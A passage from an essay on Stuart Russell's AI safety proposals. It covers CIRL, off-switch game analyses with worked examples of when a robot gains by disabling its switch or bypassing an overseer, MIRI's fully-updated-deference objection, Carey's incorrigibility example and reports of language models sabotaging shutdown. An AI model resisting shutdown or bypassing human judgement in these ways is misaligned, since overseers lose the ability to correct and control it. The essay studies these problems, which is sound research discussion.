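He was less successful at predicting what would remain difficult. In 2017 he wrote that researchers had no practical way for a machine to invent a new concept, such as "electron", or a new high-level action, such as "write slides for tomorrow's lecture". Inventing high-level actions mattered because a worthwhile task in the physical world may take billions of small movements. No machine can plan that many one at a time, so it has to group them into larger steps.

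Models have since become able to complete much longer tasks on a computer. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to finish it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete. Some of the latest tests would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

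The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Language models made this progress in a way Russell had not described, by learning concepts such as "electron" and "write slides" from human writing instead of having to invent them. As late as 2020, he said that deep learning systems couldn't read a book and then use it to design a radio telescope, and he predicted that the field would stall unless it brought back older ideas about reasoning and knowledge. He underestimated how much training on text, followed by reinforcement learning, would achieve.

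Progress is more uneven where success is hard to define. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. This fits Russell's distinction quite closely, since machines have improved most where people can say exactly what they want.

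### From a warning to a prohibition

Russell changed his position on halting AI development over the same period. In the 2017 essay he wrote that "no one is arguing that AI research be curtailed" and that those who were concerned only wanted attention paid to the dangers of badly designed systems. He did think scientists could hold back if necessary, and gave the example of a 1975 workshop, also at Asilomar, where molecular biologists decided against genetically engineering humans.

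In 2023 Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. He told the World Economic Forum that the letter's purpose was to let regulation catch up, and that people were wrong to read it as a ban on research. He was more concerned that someone could use a model like GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to write a million pieces of personalised disinformation "before lunch" than that it would go rogue, which didn't worry him much. But he thought it "completely irresponsible" for companies to go ahead with human-level AI without knowing how people would keep power over it.

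Russell went further on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released a statement on superintelligence that he had signed. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", according to the text in the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). By then, according to the announcement, leading experts thought superintelligence was less than ten years away. Russell could therefore conclude that it was time for restraint without giving up any premise of his 2017 argument.

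In the announcement, Russell calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Tegmark says in the same announcement that "experts want to ban it". Tegmark's description is closer to the proposal's text, because a company that convinced every scientist its machine was safe would still have to wait for the public to agree.

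## Russell's proposal: machines that are unsure what people want

Russell traced most of the danger to machines that pursue a fixed objective, so he proposed not giving them one. He wanted machines that would try to give people what they want while remaining uncertain about what that is. He developed this proposal in his Asilomar slides, his 2017 essay and papers with Berkeley colleagues. The sentences that other publications quote from his *Nature* review don't mention the idea.

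In the essay, Russell stated three principles:

1. The machine's purpose is to realise human values as fully as possible. It pursues nothing else for its own sake, not even staying in operation.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those values are, and it may never become completely certain.
3. The machine can learn about human values by observing the choices people make.

Russell hoped that making machines uncertain about their objectives would avoid the problem Wiener warned about, giving a machine the wrong purpose, because nobody would have to write the purpose down. He found it strange that AI researchers had studied uncertainty about the world for more than twenty years but had barely studied uncertainty about objectives. One reason, he suggested, is that this uncertainty often makes no difference. If a robot can learn nothing more about its objective, it will behave the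 same with even odds of a reward of 4 or 10 as with a certain reward of 7. Uncertainty matters when the robot can get more evidence, because asking before acting can then be worthwhile.

### Learning from what people do

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each step, and the machine works out how to collect the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine instead watches someone behave and infers the reward function that would explain the behaviour. For example, a household robot that watches its owner every morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances.

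Russell saw two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) by itself. One is that a robot that copied its owner's reward function would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising the owner's reward, so that its observations only improve its estimate of what the owner wants.

The other flaw is that standard IRL assumes the person acts as if the robot weren't there. Someone making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. She would teach the robot more by explaining the steps and showing it where she keeps the spare coffee, and the robot would learn more by asking what the button with the steam symbol is for.

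Even a fully rational person's efficient behaviour can also be ambiguous. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for a robot that sees one action and must infer which of two goals the person has. Suppose, for example, that someone who wants tea has one sensible first move, filling the kettle, while someone who wants coffee has two equally good ones, filling the kettle or switching on the espresso machine. If the robot starts with even odds and sees the person fill the kettle, it should put the chance of tea at only two-thirds. The person could settle the question by fetching the teapot first, which is slightly inefficient but makes sense only for tea.

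Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) allows for this kind of teaching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, defines it as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Russell uses "knows" loosely, as people know the difference between the sounds of "cat" and "cut" without being able to state the rule. The paper proves that the behaviour that would be best for a human acting alone is not best in this game. Good play includes the human teaching and the robot actively learning.

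*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares CIRL with standard IRL on a simulated cooking task with three ingredients and a varying number of recipes. CIRL earned more reward because the human chose actions that revealed the recipe and the robot interpreted them as hints. The task is very small, and the paper describes real-world value alignment as still far off.

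CIRL also gives Russell an answer to wireheading, in which a machine seizes control of its own reward signal. Suppose an ordinary reinforcement learner earns reward whenever its owner says "thank you". If it were powerful enough, it could force her to say it all day. In Russell's version, her thanks are only evidence of what she wants, so forcing them would destroy information the robot needs. This seems right, provided the robot has a sound understanding of what her thanks are evidence for.

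### The off-switch game

The coffee robot has a reason to resist shutdown because its objective is fixed. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), again including Russell, asked when a robot that is unsure of its objective would behave differently. Their robot has an action in mind and three options. It can act at once without consulting the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The human knows the action's value to her, *U*, but the robot has only a range of estimates with a probability for each.

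Let *p(U)* be the chance that the human allows an action worth *U*, and let E stand for the average over the robot's beliefs. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

E[*p(U)* · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

A rational human allows good actions and blocks bad ones, so the robot's expected gain from letting the human decide is never negative. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out to be either good or bad.

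For example, suppose the robot believes that *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for a human who always judges correctly, it gets +10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, which averages 6. If the human instead errs with probability *e*, whichever case she faces, waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. Waiting is then better than acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4.

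A robot that is certain *U* is +10 gains nothing by waiting for a human's judgement. Acting is worth 10, and so is waiting if the human never errs. If she errs with probability *e*, waiting is worth only 10(1 − *e*), so the robot will bypass her if it has even the slightest doubt about her judgement.

The human's choice of whether to switch the robot off must also depend on the value of the robot's action. A robot learns nothing about that value from a lightning strike that cuts its power, so it has no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning.

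Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't think robots should always defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers also can't guarantee good behaviour by making a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't pick out a plan worth proposing. In their simulations, the loss from keeping the robot deferential grew with the number of actions it could choose from. This is a problem for the use Russell had in mind, because a superintelligent machine would have an enormous number of actions to choose from.

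### When the human is a poor judge

Russell admitted that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. A robot therefore needs a good model of human error, and whether it waits for a human depends on that model.

The original paper used one convenient formula for human error and assumed that the robot's beliefs form a bell curve. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both assumptions and found that the robot's choice depends only on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's chance of judging it correctly in each case.

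The robot will leave the switch alone if its overseer is careless but disable it if she is overcautious, although most people would want caution from someone overseeing a dangerous machine. In the illustration, suppose that the human wrongly blocks good actions with probability *b* and wrongly allows bad ones with probability *a*. Waiting is then worth 6 − 6*b* − 4*a*. If she allows everything, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, so the robot has no reason to bypass her. If she catches every bad action but blocks more than two-thirds of the good ones, the robot does better without her.

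In these models, the robot's beliefs are given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the robot learn them from a person's choices between pairs of options, such as two risotto recipes. They ran 1,000 simulations with 30 error-prone choices in each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred to her, whereas robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The researchers also found that if communicating with the human carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty will bypass even a perfectly rational human. Oversight takes people's time, so such a penalty is probably normal in practice.

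The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Russell helped to test this assumption in a later paper, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes an AI helping a user delete files. The user knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. The four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

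| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair can average 1.75 if the AI runs the old code without asking and waits only when it has the new code. So an AI that shares her aims exactly, and knows that she is perfectly rational, still does best by sometimes acting without asking her.

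The AI could tell her which code it has, and if it can pass on everything it has observed, it can safely leave the decision to her. But Garber and colleagues found that allowing partial communication or giving the human more information sometimes makes the AI defer less. A superintelligent machine would presumably know a great deal that it couldn't explain, so this result seriously weakens the reassurance the 2016 theorem seemed to offer.

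### When the robot has learned enough

Waiting is useful to the robot only because the human knows something it doesn't. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, bases an objection on this in *Problem of fully updated deference*. It argues that a capable AI would do better to avoid shutdown, learn all it could by studying people, and then act on its own conclusions. By then it would have no reason to defer. If it could foresee this, it would have a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

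If the robot in the illustration could disable its switch, watch the human until it knew *U*, and only then decide, it would average 6, which is as much as it gets from a perfect judge and more than it gets from anyone who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this problem. In their game the robot learns only from the human's decision, and they noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch first and learn afterwards.

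If such a robot came to know what people want, this might do little harm. The worry is that it never can, because its prior, a list of possible human values with a probability for each, may leave out the right ones. No evidence can lead the robot to a possibility that isn't on the list. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines an AI that has learned to care about people's favourite colour but otherwise wants to fill the universe with paperclips. When people try to switch it off, it asks their favourite colour, kills them, and makes the paperclips that colour.

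Russell replied in the same post that finding a procedure for learning human values was much more tractable than writing the values down, just as writing a square-root algorithm is easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. He also argued that the AI would let itself be switched off because it would start with a weak prior and converge only gradually. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning procedure would almost certainly be simpler than human values. But he answered that if the procedure converges on the wrong values, the AI still has no reason to accept shutdown.

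Russell is right that learning values is a more promising task than listing them, but Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the off switch. People want the switch mainly in case they have designed the machine badly, and the theorem assumes that they haven't. Russell concedes something similar in his later summaries. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he wrote that a CIRL robot is sure not to leave people worse off only under "certain assumptions about the support and bias" of its prior, where the support is the list of possibilities the prior allows.

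*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) had already given a numerical example of this problem. Carey's robot has a 10% chance of carrying a sign error in its reward function, and in half of those cases the error makes a loss of 50 look like a gain of 54. The robot then pursues the loss whatever the human orders, even if she orders it to shut down. These cases lower her average payoff by 2.5, and since she can never gain more than 2, she loses overall whatever she does. If engineers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, she can gain an average of 0.9. But the robot will still bypass its shutdown button if it finds a way to, and Carey found no satisfactory way to remove that incentive.

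Carey concluded that designers should aim for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. This is sensible engineering, but it gives up much of what made Russell's proposal attractive, because deference would no longer follow simply from the machine's objective of helping people. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, similarly want a shutdown order to take absolute priority, so that no benefit from finishing a task, however large, could outweigh it. They had a practical reason for concern, since other researchers had found that several leading language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

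*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that an agent which cares about respecting people's preferences would not be indifferent between obeying a request to shut down and evading it, because the request shows what people want. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about people's preferences in the right way, but much less reassuring about one with a sign error.

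### Other people, and the same person later

The basic version of CIRL involves only one human. Real machines would have to weigh the conflicting preferences of many people, and some people's preferences are evil. Russell suggested filtering these out with a version of Kant's categorical imperative. If everyone had a reward function that gave no weight to other people's well-being, nobody would get much reward, so such a function is in a sense inconsistent. This test might rule out pure selfishness, but most political and moral conflicts are between people who care about others and still disagree, so Tegmark's question about whose goals a machine should have remains open.

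One person may not have a settled ranking either. Developers commonly train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that the answers can't be compared. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people forced to choose may choose at random and later reverse themselves, which makes them look irrational. In the off-switch game, the machine has a reason to bypass people who look irrational.

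People's preferences also change, and a machine might change them deliberately to make them easier to satisfy. In 2017, Russell proposed requiring the robot to serve the person's original reward function, so that it would gain nothing by changing her preferences. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and a robot that kept serving the preferences someone had at twenty would be unhelpful or even harmful. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, treated this as an open problem, asking whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two.

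### The principles in *Human Compatible*

Russell's 2019 book keeps the three principles nearly intact. The clearest change is from "values" to "preferences". Russell uses "preference" to mean a ranking of whole possible futures, so the new word is more precise and less likely to suggest that he wanted machines to learn a moral code.

Russell changed the machine's "purpose" in the essay to its "only objective" in the book, a phrase he had already used at Asilomar. The principle about learning also became stronger. The slides called human behaviour the "best source" of information about what people want, the essay described it as something machines could learn from, and the book called it the "ultimate source". By 2022 Russell counted commands, inaction, artefacts and even social structures as evidence from behaviour, so the principle excludes very little. He also renamed CIRL games "assistance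 games", which is easier to say and no longer suggests that the robot only watches.

Russell had already made most of the technical argument in 2017, including the point about reward signals. The book added a longer reply to sceptics, a chapter on present misuses of AI and a discussion of how hard it is to choose the prior. *Book Review* (2020), Slate Star Codex's review of the book, describes a robot that gets excellent evidence that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, but she values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that possibility, it can't learn it. If it considers every possibility, it learns only what she would pay at 12:08 a.m. on one particular day in January. Russell wrote that there was "no working example" of a system that solves this.

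The Astral Codex Ten post reports MIRI's view that nobody knows how to build such a machine with current methods, because developers train modern AI by rewarding good outputs, and that process has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about what people want. Russell answered that this was true only of systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. The success of language models has since made such a combination look less likely.
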